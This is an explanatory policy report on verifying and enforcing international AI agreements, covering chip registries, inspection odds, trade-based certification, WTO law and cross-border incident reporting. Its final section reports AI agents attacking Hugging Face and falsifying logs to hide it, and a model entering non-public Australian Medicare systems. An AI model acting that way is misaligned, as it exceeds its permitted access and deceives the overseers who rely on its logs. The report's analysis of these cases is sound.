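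**Chips** are physical objects that inspectors can count, and the most advanced AI chips are rare. Belfield and colleagues estimate that they make up about one in 400,000 of all chips.

Data centres are large buildings with heavy power connections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing an IAEA practice called design information verification, in which a state hands over a facility's plans and inspectors check them against the building.

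Training runs are harder to check, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Power measurements may help to distinguish the two, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but this is uncertain. If a monitor that reads power use mistook permitted work for forbidden training 1 percent of the time, weekly checks of 100 law-abiding sites would produce about 52 false alarms a year. Each would need a follow-up visit or an explanation, and a real breach could easily be mistaken for another false alarm.

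Files of test results can be altered, so the best check is to repeat the test, which requires access to the model. An assessor also has to know that the tested model is the one in use. Comparing digital fingerprints of the two models' weights would settle this, but someone would have to take the fingerprint of the model in use on the company's own servers. Each change to a released model would require a new fingerprint, and the rule would have to specify how large a change requires a new test.

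### Following the chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how governments could track chips. Each state-of-the-art chip would get a unique identity number. A registry would record every transfer of the chip, from the factory to the data centre, and its eventual destruction. The registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

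The registry would rely on what these companies report, so Belfield adds a chain of custody and random audits. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder is responsible, which gives every dealer a reason to check the next buyer. Auditors would only need to check a sample of chips, because a hidden training run needs thousands of them and the sample would probably reveal that some were missing.

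A registry records where chips are but not how they are used, so Belfield proposes that the largest data centres give auditors regular, anonymised usage reports. Auditors could check a report by sending random chips a cryptographic puzzle with a short deadline. An idle chip can solve it in time, while a chip busy with other work probably cannot. The auditor learns whether the chip was in use but nothing about the computation. This would expose a company that trained a model on chips it had reported as idle, but not one that reported those chips as busy serving customers, as a company hiding a training run surely would.

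### Hardware features and how ready they are

Other proposals would build the check into the chip. One is a location test, in which a trusted computer sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be.

In optical fibre a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the computer is in Frankfurt and the chip is 100 kilometres away, the reply can arrive after 1 millisecond. If a smuggler has moved the chip to Shanghai, nearly 9,000 kilometres away, the reply takes about 90 milliseconds. Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China at "a few microseconds", but the true delay is thousands of times longer, which makes the test easier than he suggests. A fast reply shows that the chip's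 key is nearby, but a slow one proves little by itself, since the network may be congested. The test can be defeated if someone extracts the key from the chip and leaves it in a small computer near Frankfurt, because the replies will then be on time while the chip works elsewhere.

Another proposal limits how fast chips can exchange data. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to share results constantly, while a small group of chips can answer a user's question. Under MIRI's draft, the verification body could restrict the connections between chips so that large-scale training becomes impractical while existing services keep running. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that developers are learning to train models across many smaller clusters. The limit becomes less effective as they get better at working with slow connections.

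Belfield also describes chips that would need regular electronic permission from an outside party to keep working. This is closer to enforcement than to gathering evidence.

The more mundane verification methods are closest to being ready for use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a data centre as highly feasible in less than two years. This monitoring is modelled on START, the 1991 treaty that let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of each other's missile factories.

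| Method | What exists already | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of gates and fences | Fences, cameras and a treaty precedent | Agreement to monitor them jointly |
| Cameras trained on the chips | Data centres already use security cameras | Inspectors would probably want to install their own |
| Chip registry | Six large companies able to report transfers | A legal duty to report, and audits |
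| Usage reports with puzzles | A published method | Trials, and a way to tell permitted work from forbidden training |
| Location tests | A well-developed concept | Keys that nobody can extract, and chips that hold them |
| Limits on chip connections | A place in MIRI's draft treaty | New or altered chips, and progress in decentralised training |

The gates, cameras and registry could show that chips have not moved, which is enough to support limits on who owns them. Checking what the chips compute depends on the less mature methods, so a ceiling on training is harder to verify than a limit on chip sales.

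### Belfield's steps towards an International AI Agency

Somebody would have to operate all this. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would write safeguards, monitor compliance and help members to benefit from the technology. Unlike the body that Trager and colleagues propose, which would certify whole jurisdictions, this agency would look at individual companies and data centres. Belfield doesn't expect governments to found it in one go, and sets out five steps:

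1. **Joint evaluations.** National institutes test the newest models and share the results, at least confidentially.
2. **A network of institutes.** The institutes build secure ways to exchange data and warnings, such as the date on which a company plans to start a training run. If they agree on the best way to run a test and their governments adopt it, they have in effect written a standard.
3. **Agreed safeguards.** Governments use the regular AI summits to settle which levels of risk call for which precautions, ideally with a permanent secretariat to follow up between meetings.
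4. **Monitoring.** Officials compare what companies publish with their legal duties and with independent findings, then try out remote checks such as the puzzles.
5. **Trial inspections.** Auditors visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen racks of chips for signs of tampering.

The first two steps have largely happened, since the network exists and has run joint tests. The third has stalled. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments planned to work with companies to identify thresholds for severe risk and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France in 2025. The Paris Call of November 2026 still set no thresholds. The Hiroshima reports supply some of the material for the fourth step, but the OECD does not check them against independent findings.

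This sequence makes sense because a government gives up little by comparing test methods, while agreed safeguards would commit it to act when its own company's model fails. Belfield expects each step to create pressure for the next, because countries with rules won't want others to undercut them. That could happen, but a government can also use the early steps as a reason to put off the later ones.

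Belfield stresses that the IAEA was also slow to agree its model inspection agreement, which came only some thirteen years after its founding. AI governance may not have that long. Even at the slower rate given earlier for the fall in compute, the capabilities now at the frontier would no longer require the largest clusters in four years. Inspectors who began watching those clusters then would still cover the newest models, but would miss today's frontier capabilities being developed on smaller ones.

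He also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese anger at export controls and Western fear of espionage. Such an agency could reassure its members about one another but could not verify a limit agreed between the United States and China.

### The odds of catching a cheat

Inspections can deter violations without being certain to detect them. Suppose a treaty covers 100 declared data centres, one of which is breaking the rules. In each round, inspectors visit 10 centres chosen at random and always notice a breach at a site they visit. They have a 10 percent chance of finding the breach in any one round. The chance of missing it in eight rounds is 0.9^8, or about 43 percent, so the chance of finding it within eight rounds is about 57 percent.

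| Rounds | Inspectors notice every breach they visit | Inspectors notice half | The breach is at an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 4 | 34% | 19% | 0% |
| 8 | 57% | 34% | 0% |
| 16 | 81% | 56% | 0% |
| 29 | 95% | 77% | 0% |

These figures assume that the breach continues. With a round every three months, eight rounds take two years, but a training run may last only three or four months. A cheat who starts just after one round and finishes soon after the next faces a single 10 percent chance of being caught, unless the run leaves traces that a later inspector can find. Sealed logs and cameras therefore help even if nobody watches them live, because inspectors can use them to check what happened between visits. Visiting more sites also helps. With 30 visits a round, the chance of detecting a continuing breach within eight rounds is 94 percent.

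In the race described earlier, a state gained one point by cheating. If the chance of being caught were 57 percent, the penalty would have to exceed about 1.75 points to deter cheating. At 10 percent, it would have to exceed 10 points, more than any payoff in that game.

Inspectors choose sites from a list of declared data centres, so an undeclared one has no chance of being inspected. If there is an even chance that the breach is at an undeclared site, the probability of finding it after eight rounds falls from 57 percent to about 28 percent. A cheat who knows how inspectors work will deliberately use an undeclared site, and better inspections of declared sites strengthen the reason to do so.

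Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while IAEA inspectors visited its declared facilities, and the agency's inspection powers were strengthened in 1997 in response. The equivalent for AI would be a search for missing chips. If a registry records a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for only 970,000 at declared sites, the missing 30,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 97 days, at the speed assumed earlier. A 3 percent gap would therefore be enough to hide a run at the American reporting threshold, so the registry's error would have to be well below 3 percent, including any error in recording chips that wore out or broke.

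An agency would need other evidence to find the missing chips. Thirty thousand of them, with cooling, use roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends using satellite and infrared images, as well as news reports and social media posts about construction, to identify suspicious sites for inspection. These methods would work better for finding one large building than thirty small ones, and the agency would also need the right to visit sites a state has not declared.

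### How far the IAEA comparison goes

Two features of nuclear inspection, the small number of suppliers and the large size of the facilities, carry over well to AI. Belfield points out that each type of equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He expects a frontier training run in 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Uranium enrichment plants and data centres that train frontier models are both expensive, and both put a controllable input through a long process that inspectors can watch.

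Belfield uses this to answer critics who say that AI is intangible software. The answer works for training but not for what comes afterwards. Unlike enriched uranium, a model's weights can easily be copied, and running the copy takes far fewer chips than training did. Counting chips or buildings would not reveal that someone had stolen the weights. Inspection therefore has to happen before the weights leave the building, and after training it depends on the developer's security to keep them there. When Belfield wrote, no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

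Better algorithms cause a different problem, because they keep lowering the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Governments would therefore have to renegotiate any compute threshold every year or two. The IAEA's thresholds stay roughly fixed because they depend on physics. For example, it treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb. Belfield assumes that progress will keep requiring more compute, and concedes that better algorithms or distributed training would make his proposals "much less motivating". Both have since advanced, though the largest developers are also building larger clusters than ever.

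Finally, governments do not agree on the danger of AI, whereas in 1957 everyone knew what a nuclear weapon does. Belfield replies that governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that evaluations will provide evidence of how serious the threat is. The evaluations have helped, but the UN panel still could not reach confident conclusions about misuse by private groups, and the American government rejects the kind of agency that would act on their results.

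Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She lists further differences, including that private companies lead AI development and that AI has uses throughout the economy. The second matters a great deal to inspectors because an enrichment plant has one product, while a large data centre may be processing a hospital's records alongside a training run. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it is instructive to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) recommends asking which functions AI governance needs instead of which institution to copy. Microsoft is one of the companies an agency would inspect, but the advice is sound. The nuclear model fits the tracking of chips and the inspection of very large training sites, but it offers little for models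 already in circulation.

### What the inspected stand to lose

Companies fear that inspections will expose their trade secrets, which is why the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. AI developers have more to protect, because a competitor could learn a good deal from a cluster's layout and power use, and anyone who stole the weights would have the product itself. Belfield would limit inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors would only check a random selection of chips for tampering with the monitoring equipment. This would protect secrets fairly well, but verification would depend almost entirely on that equipment.

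States have similar fears about spies. Soviet objections to on-site inspection blocked arms control agreements for years, until the United States and the Soviet Union settled in the early 1970s for what each could see from outside with satellites, aircraft and seismographs. States can use these methods to find a data centre, but not to tell what it is computing. MIRI's draft proposes, as a compromise, more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. Military data centres remain difficult to inspect because states most want to protect them from the rivals who most want to see inside.

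The burden would also be uneven. The United States has about five times as much AI computing capacity as China, so if inspections were proportional to capacity, it would be inspected about five times as often. American officials could see this as exposing most of their industry in exchange for access to a much smaller one. Chinese officials might compare a ceiling on training with the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. According to one account that Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected that plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

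Countries that accept IAEA inspections can get help with civilian nuclear technology. In Belfield's plan, the equivalent reward is access to advanced chips. This could persuade large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but it offers nothing to the United States, which already has the chips, and Belfield does not expect China to join. Inspection matters most for the United States and China, and the main thing they stand to gain is a view into each other's data centres.

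## Enforcing the rules

An inspector who finds a hidden training run can report it, but someone else has to penalize the violation. International bodies can seldom do this. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, audits its members but cannot punish them. The IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China both have a veto there, so a similar referral would be useless against the two leading AI powers. National governments therefore do most of the enforcement and can act against a company, a product or a state.

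If a developer releases a model that failed an agreed test on biological weapons, its own government can fine it. Foreign governments may have no power over the company, but they can keep the model off their own markets. If the developer's government knew about the failure and did nothing, foreign governments can act against the whole country, for example by refusing to sell it chips. This also punishes careful companies there, but it gives their government a reason to fix the problem.

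| Means | Usual target | Who carries it out | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | States and companies | A body that publishes audits or a list of offenders | Customers and voters do not care |
| Loss of membership | States | The other members | The offender gains little from belonging |
| Refused market access | Products, and through them companies and states | Importing countries | The buyer needs the product more than the seller needs the buyer |
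| Refused inputs | Companies and states | Countries that supply chips or models | The target has enough already or can make its own |
| Fines | Companies | A regulator with jurisdiction | The company has no sales or assets within reach |

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would enforce AI rules through trade. Their plan, jurisdictional certification, approves a country's system of AI regulation instead of approving a company or a model. It would work in six steps:

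1. Governments that already regulate AI agree on minimum standards and help other countries to set up regulators.
2. A group of them founds an International AI Organization (IAIO), which turns the standards into requirements for national regulatory systems.
3. Each country writes the requirements into its own law. For example, it might license frontier models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed companies.
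4. The IAIO audits the country. It checks the laws and also whether the regulator applies them effectively.
5. Certified countries ban AI products whose supply chains involve an uncertified country.
6. They also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries, and agree not to undercut one another's refusals.

Companies would deal mainly with their own national regulator, which would keep their trade secrets from foreign officials. This would partly address the fear of espionage that makes inspections contentious. The plan also would not need a global police force, because each importing country would refuse products under its own law.

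The pressure could spread well beyond the uncertified country. A company there that sells translation software would lose its customers in Germany. A Brazilian carmaker that builds the software into its cars would lose its German sales too, even though Brazil is certified, so it would have a reason to find another supplier.

Refusing trade also hurts the country that refuses. Suppose the ban costs each member 1 point a year. A member that quietly keeps importing saves that point and leaves the others to apply the pressure, and if every member does this, nobody enforces the rules. Trager and colleagues suggest making participation in the ban a condition of certification. If losing certification costs 3 points, a member that skips the ban saves 1 point but loses 3, so it is better off enforcing the ban.

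This works only if the other members would decertify one that cheats. They might decertify a small country but would hesitate to cut themselves off from the United States or the EU. Trager and colleagues concede that if a key state left, others might follow until enforcement became voluntary again or the agreement collapsed.

Tracing AI through supply chains would be harder still. Inspecting a car would not reveal whether its engineers had used an uncertified model. If a German company downloads a model with published weights and runs it in Munich, no shipment passes through customs. The import ban would be far easier to apply to sales of AI models and services themselves, which come from a fairly small number of companies.

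The United States has no federal licensing system for frontier models, so it would fail its first audit under the licensing example above. The White House, which rejects global governance of AI, is unlikely to help found an organisation that would judge American law inadequate.

### The Secure Chips Agreement and Macron's proposal

Belfield would use only the export side of this plan. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Members would export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to states that his proposed International AI Agency had found to comply with its safeguards. They would lift the restriction on a state once it came into compliance.

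Being refused chips is a serious penalty for two reasons. New generations arrive so quickly that a country cannot stockpile enough to stay competitive for long, and very few countries make chips or the equipment used to produce them, so a refused buyer has almost no other suppliers. Belfield thinks members would enforce the agreement out of self-interest, because a "compute haven" with no rules would undercut their own companies and endanger their citizens.

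Hardware could also make the penalty more precise. Members could sell a buyer they don't fully trust only chips with the connection limits described earlier. Another option is multiparty control, under which chips start a frontier training run only after several parties approve it cryptographically. Each party would have a veto, so members could stop a run before it started instead of punishing it afterwards.

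In a video message to the AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026, Macron argued that access to markets should be conditional on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, dpa-AFX reported. As reported, the proposal does not specify whether companies or governments would have to agree, or who would judge whether they comply.

If the condition applied to companies, Google and Meta could meet it by signing. This would require little of them, since most of the call's duties are procedural. But its promises on independent evaluation and shutdown mechanisms would make reasonable entry requirements. A regulator could ask to see an evaluation report and a demonstration of the shutdown before a model goes on sale. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers also promised to strengthen their internal oversight. That promise is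 much harder to use as a condition, because nobody has said how much oversight is enough.

If the condition applied to governments, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose sales because Washington has not signed, even though both companies have. France could not impose either version alone, since the EU makes trade policy for all its members. The signatories also may not want a uniform rule. Libnanews reported that Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

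| | Jurisdictional certification | Secure Chips Agreement | Macron's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | A country regulates AI to an agreed standard | A country complies with an international agency's safeguards | Agreement to the Paris Call's principles |
| Who judges | A new IAIO | A new International AI Agency | Not settled |
| What members refuse | AI products, chips and models | Large quantities of advanced chips | Access to their markets |
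| Whose participation matters most | Large importers and chip suppliers | Five chip-supplying states | Large importers, above all the EU |

Macron's condition could take effect soonest because it needs no new institution, but it tests only whether someone has made a promise. The two older plans would take years to set up, but their test is more useful because it covers whether a country acts on its promise.

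### Aviation: access to airports

Trager and colleagues model their plan on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. National regulators then decide how to respond. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards, and it can restrict airlines from countries whose regulators do not. China and the EU have related policies.

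The penalty can be narrower than a ban. When the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. India lost its rating in January 2014 and recovered it in April 2015. Both governments had to improve their regulators before their airlines could grow in the American market. Jurisdictional certification would put the same kind of pressure on governments.

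As evidence of success, Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Flying has become far safer, but these figures are weak evidence that the audits worked, because ICAO began auditing states only in the 1990s, and aircraft, radar and pilot training improved throughout the period.

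The leverage came from controlling access to airports that airlines need. A foreign chatbot is also harder to keep out than an airline, because users in New York can reach it through a VPN that hides their location, while a plane cannot land there unnoticed.

### Finance: fear among banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. It cannot fine anyone, but it reviews countries and puts those with weak controls on a "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a "black list". Banks do much of the enforcing, because dealing with a listed country means more checks and risk for them.

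The lists appear to hurt the countries on them. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows to emerging and developing countries by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Part of the fall may reflect other troubles those countries had at the time, but even a much smaller loss would concern a finance minister.

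Countries have also changed their laws. The share in compliance with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, according to FATF figures that Trager and colleagues cite. However, the same FATF report found that about half of the countries it assessed had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, but fewer than one in ten applied them effectively. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. An AI regime could easily repeat this pattern if dozens of countries pass a model law but few hire people who can test AI systems.

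Powerful countries may also find it easier to avoid the penalty. In 2016 the FATF rated the United States non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership, but the country did well enough in other areas to stay off the lists.

Banks avoid listed countries partly because their own regulators can punish them for careless dealings. An AI list would need a similar source of pressure, because a hospital that buys software from a listed country faces no such risk unless the law makes it liable for the harm. Trager and colleagues want new liability rules alongside licensing. Without such rules, a list would do little more than publicize the countries on it.

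### Ozone: a ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, relied on trade more directly. From 1990 its members had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they also had to ban exports to them. They later banned imports from these countries of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that had not joined could still trade if the members found that it was following the rules, an arrangement that resembles certification.

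Every UN member state eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out roughly 98 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. The trade measures were only part of the reason. Richer members also paid into a fund that covered developing countries' extra costs, and a few chemical companies were able to develop substitutes. Frontier AI models have no obvious substitute that would let a country give them up without loss.

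The members also considered banning products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them, but concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. The import ban in the AI plan faces the same problem on a larger scale, because most goods that a model helped to design contain no trace of it.

Illegal CFC production was also easier to detect than a secret AI training run, because the gas escapes into the atmosphere and a training run emits nothing comparable. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again, and they later used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

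### Whether treaties achieve their aims

These three cases are among the better-known successes, so they may make international rules look more effective than they are. Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed the evidence more broadly in *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (PNAS, 2022). They collected 224 studies of the effects of treaties and statistically combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones in a meta-analysis.

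Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not. Hoffman and colleagues examined features of treaty design and found that only enforcement mechanisms might improve results outside trade and finance. They also found that successful treaties worked more through socialisation and changing norms than through long legal processes.

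Trager and colleagues cite this study as evidence that agreements with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance laws are most likely to succeed. This conflates two findings. The strong result concerns treaties about trade or finance. An AI safety treaty enforced through trade penalties would have a different subject, and the evidence that enforcement helps such treaties is weaker.

The study has other limits. Governments choose which treaties to join, so researchers cannot easily separate a treaty's effect from its signatories' intentions. Governments may also accept strict enforcement mostly where they already plan to comply. The 224 studies cover a small share of the more than 250,000 existing treaties, and those treaties are mostly unlike anything proposed for AI. A treaty can also be useful without measurable improvement, if things would otherwise have got worse.

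The study is still evidence against an AI treaty without enforcement provisions, since most such treaties outside trade and finance have had disappointing results. It gives moderate support to adding these provisions but does not show how strong they have to be.

### How large the penalty has to be

Let *g* be the gain from cheating, *p* the chance that the other side detects it, and *F* the penalty that follows. Cheating brings *g* − *pF* on average, so, roughly, the penalty deters only if *pF* is greater than *g*. In the race between two states described earlier, the gain was 1 point, so the penalty has to exceed 1/*p* points.

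Governments may leave a detected breach unpunished because they dispute the evidence or decide that a confrontation is not worth it. If they punish only half of the breaches they detect, the penalty has to be twice as large to deter equally well. The table uses the detection probabilities from the earlier example of inspecting 100 data centres.

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed, if punishment always follows | Penalty must exceed, if it follows half the time |
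|---|---|---|
| 10% (one round of inspections) | 10 | 20 |
| 28% (eight rounds, but the breach may be at an undeclared site) | 3.5 | 7 |
| 57% (eight rounds at declared sites) | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 94% (eight rounds with three times as many visits) | 1.06 | 2.1 |

Suppose that exclusion from foreign markets costs a country 2 points a year. If a violation has a 57 percent chance of being detected and detection always leads to punishment, an exclusion of just under a year is enough to deter it. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, the exclusion has to last more than five years, or more than ten if governments punish only half of the violations they detect. Few governments would keep up a costly trade ban for ten years, and if a state hopes to win the AI race in three years, the years of exclusion after that would hardly deter it.

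The penalty needed is smaller if a cheat that is caught also loses everything it gained. It then has to exceed only 0.75 points at a 57 percent chance of detection, though still 9 points at 10 percent. A regulator can remove much of a company's commercial gain by ordering it to withdraw an illegal model from sale. But foreign governments cannot erase what a state learned from a secret training run or be sure that it has deleted every copy of the weights.

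Better detection therefore deters more than harsher punishment, at least when detection starts from a low level. It also makes the threat more believable because it allows smaller penalties, and governments are more likely to carry out a penalty of 2 points than one of 20. The formula assumes that governments weigh average outcomes, which they often do not. A smaller threat may deter a cautious government, while one that believes its survival depends on winning may ignore any penalty that others can impose.

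### The suppliers are among those to be bound

One objection to both chip-based plans is that the states controlling the chip supply are among those the rules most need to restrain. Belfield lists the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the countries whose companies control the key steps in making chips. The United States also has most of the world's AI computing capacity. If an American company broke the rules, the agreement would depend on the US government to withhold chips from its own industry.

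In theory the other four could act without the United States, because factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's most advanced chips using Dutch machines. But all four rely on the United States for their defence, and it is hard to imagine Taiwan refusing chips to the country it would need most in a war with China.

The threat is also weak against China because suppliers have little left to withhold. American controls have restricted its access to the best chips since October 2022. Belfield replies that his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to them if others could verify its compliance. Such an offer could be as effective as a threat, but American politicians support the controls largely because they slow a rival, and would have to give up that advantage in return for safety commitments.

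Belfield admits that export controls also encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking, though in 2024 he thought smuggling was relatively small. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China that year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At the speed assumed earlier, 140,000 chips working together could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, so this overstates the danger, but it shows the scale of smuggling that would matter.

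If the United States and China agreed on a limit, chip suppliers could still stop a third country from hosting companies that wanted to escape it. This is perhaps the best argument for the Secure Chips Agreement, but it applies only after both countries have accepted a limit for other reasons. If one of them broke the limit, the other's main penalty would be to stop keeping it too, which would return both to the race.

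Importers have more power over American companies, which want to sell abroad. At present, though, importers are mostly the dependent side, so they cannot easily threaten to stop buying. When Washington barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" and asked the United States to share its best AI with its partners, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported that the G7 then discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the same summit that the EU's use of the best models was in both sides' interest.

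Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could shut it off at any moment. Customers are already looking for alternatives. *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that in December 2026 von der Leyen cited American and Chinese restrictions on technology as a reason for Europe to invest where its dependence is riskiest. At the same conference, 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than 3 billion euros. Belfield expects the infrastructure for a frontier training run in 2030 to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so Europe will depend on foreign suppliers for some time. But each time a supplier cuts off access, customers have more reason to build an independent supply, and the penalty will be weaker once they leave.

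### Whether trade law allows it

A ban on AI products from uncertified countries would probably break the basic rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its members may not ban imports at will and must treat similar goods from all other members alike. Trager and colleagues note that it is debatable whether these rules cover AI, since no WTO agreement deals with it specifically. However, past rulings have applied trade law to new technologies.

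The ban would therefore need an exception. WTO law allows measures necessary to protect life or health if they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. To decide whether a measure is necessary, judges consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that an AI ban would probably qualify if it actually reduced the risk. They add that trade law favours measures based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

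The most useful precedent is a dispute from the 1990s, when the United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 its Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but found that the United States had applied it in a discriminatory way. The United States had in effect demanded that other countries copy its programme, had negotiated seriously with only some of them, and had turned away shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods simply because it came from an uncertified country.

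The United States then changed the scheme to accept foreign programmes that were comparable in effectiveness and to admit individual shipments of turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries. It also tried to negotiate with all the countries concerned. The Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme in 2001.

The ruling is encouraging for jurisdictional certification because it shows that a ban based on how a country regulates its producers can be lawful. But it also suggests that a careful AI developer in an uncertified country may need its own route into the market. Such a route would be fairer but would weaken the plan, because the country's best companies would no longer have a reason to press their government for better regulation.

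Macron's condition would be harder to defend if it required only a signature. A signature contributes little to safety, because a developer could sign and still sell a dangerous model, or refuse and sell a safe one, and testing the model itself would be an obvious alternative. Requiring models to pass an independent evaluation would be much easier to defend, provided that European companies had to meet the same requirement. In 2005, the Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict online gambling to protect public morals, but faulted it for failing to show that the restrictions applied equally to domestic companies offering bets on horse races.

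Governments could instead invoke national security. The WTO agreements let a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests, mainly in circumstances such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each government may judge for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, ruling in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that judges may examine whether an emergency exists. A ban on a model that helps people make pathogens might qualify during a crisis, but a permanent certification scheme fits the exception poorly.

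A WTO ruling against the scheme might not end it. The Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, and a government that loses before a panel can now often stall the case by appealing. China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in 2022, but the challenge did not end them. For importing countries that ban American AI, retaliation is therefore a greater concern than a ruling, since the United States could impose tariffs or cut off the models and chips they still want.

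## Reporting incidents across borders

Penalties work against governments and companies that break rules on purpose, but when an AI system causes damage by accident, the people at risk first need a warning. Even governments that reject an international AI authority may want such warnings, and the United States and China have agreed in principle to exchange them.

### What counts as an incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. The OECD's 2024 definition covers injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm but did not, because a safeguard worked, someone intervened or the people involved were lucky. An alert is a message to someone who may need to act, often sent before the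 sender knows whether the event is an incident, a near miss or neither.

If a Canadian company's AI agent gets into a Norwegian power company's network, Canada can notify Norway, the Canadian company can report the incident publicly, and officials from both countries can work together to shut the agent down. Notification has to be fast and can stay confidential. Public reporting helps other developers avoid the same mistake, but it should usually wait until the power company has repaired the flaw. A joint response requires both governments to have the legal power to act.

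### Two intrusions in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on 26 August that about 700 agents had taken part. The agents also falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA.

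For a week after the attack ended, nobody could have sent an accurate warning because OpenAI had not yet identified the source. The falsified logs are a particular problem for incident reporting because a developer relies on its logs to work out what happened.

The Australian case took longer to be disclosed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in June, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government only in September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly confirmed the access that month. OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached individual patients' records. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability*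 reported that a later Australian government review found that the model had accessed no sensitive personal data. If the model had copied patients' records, Australia would have lost about three months in which to warn them.

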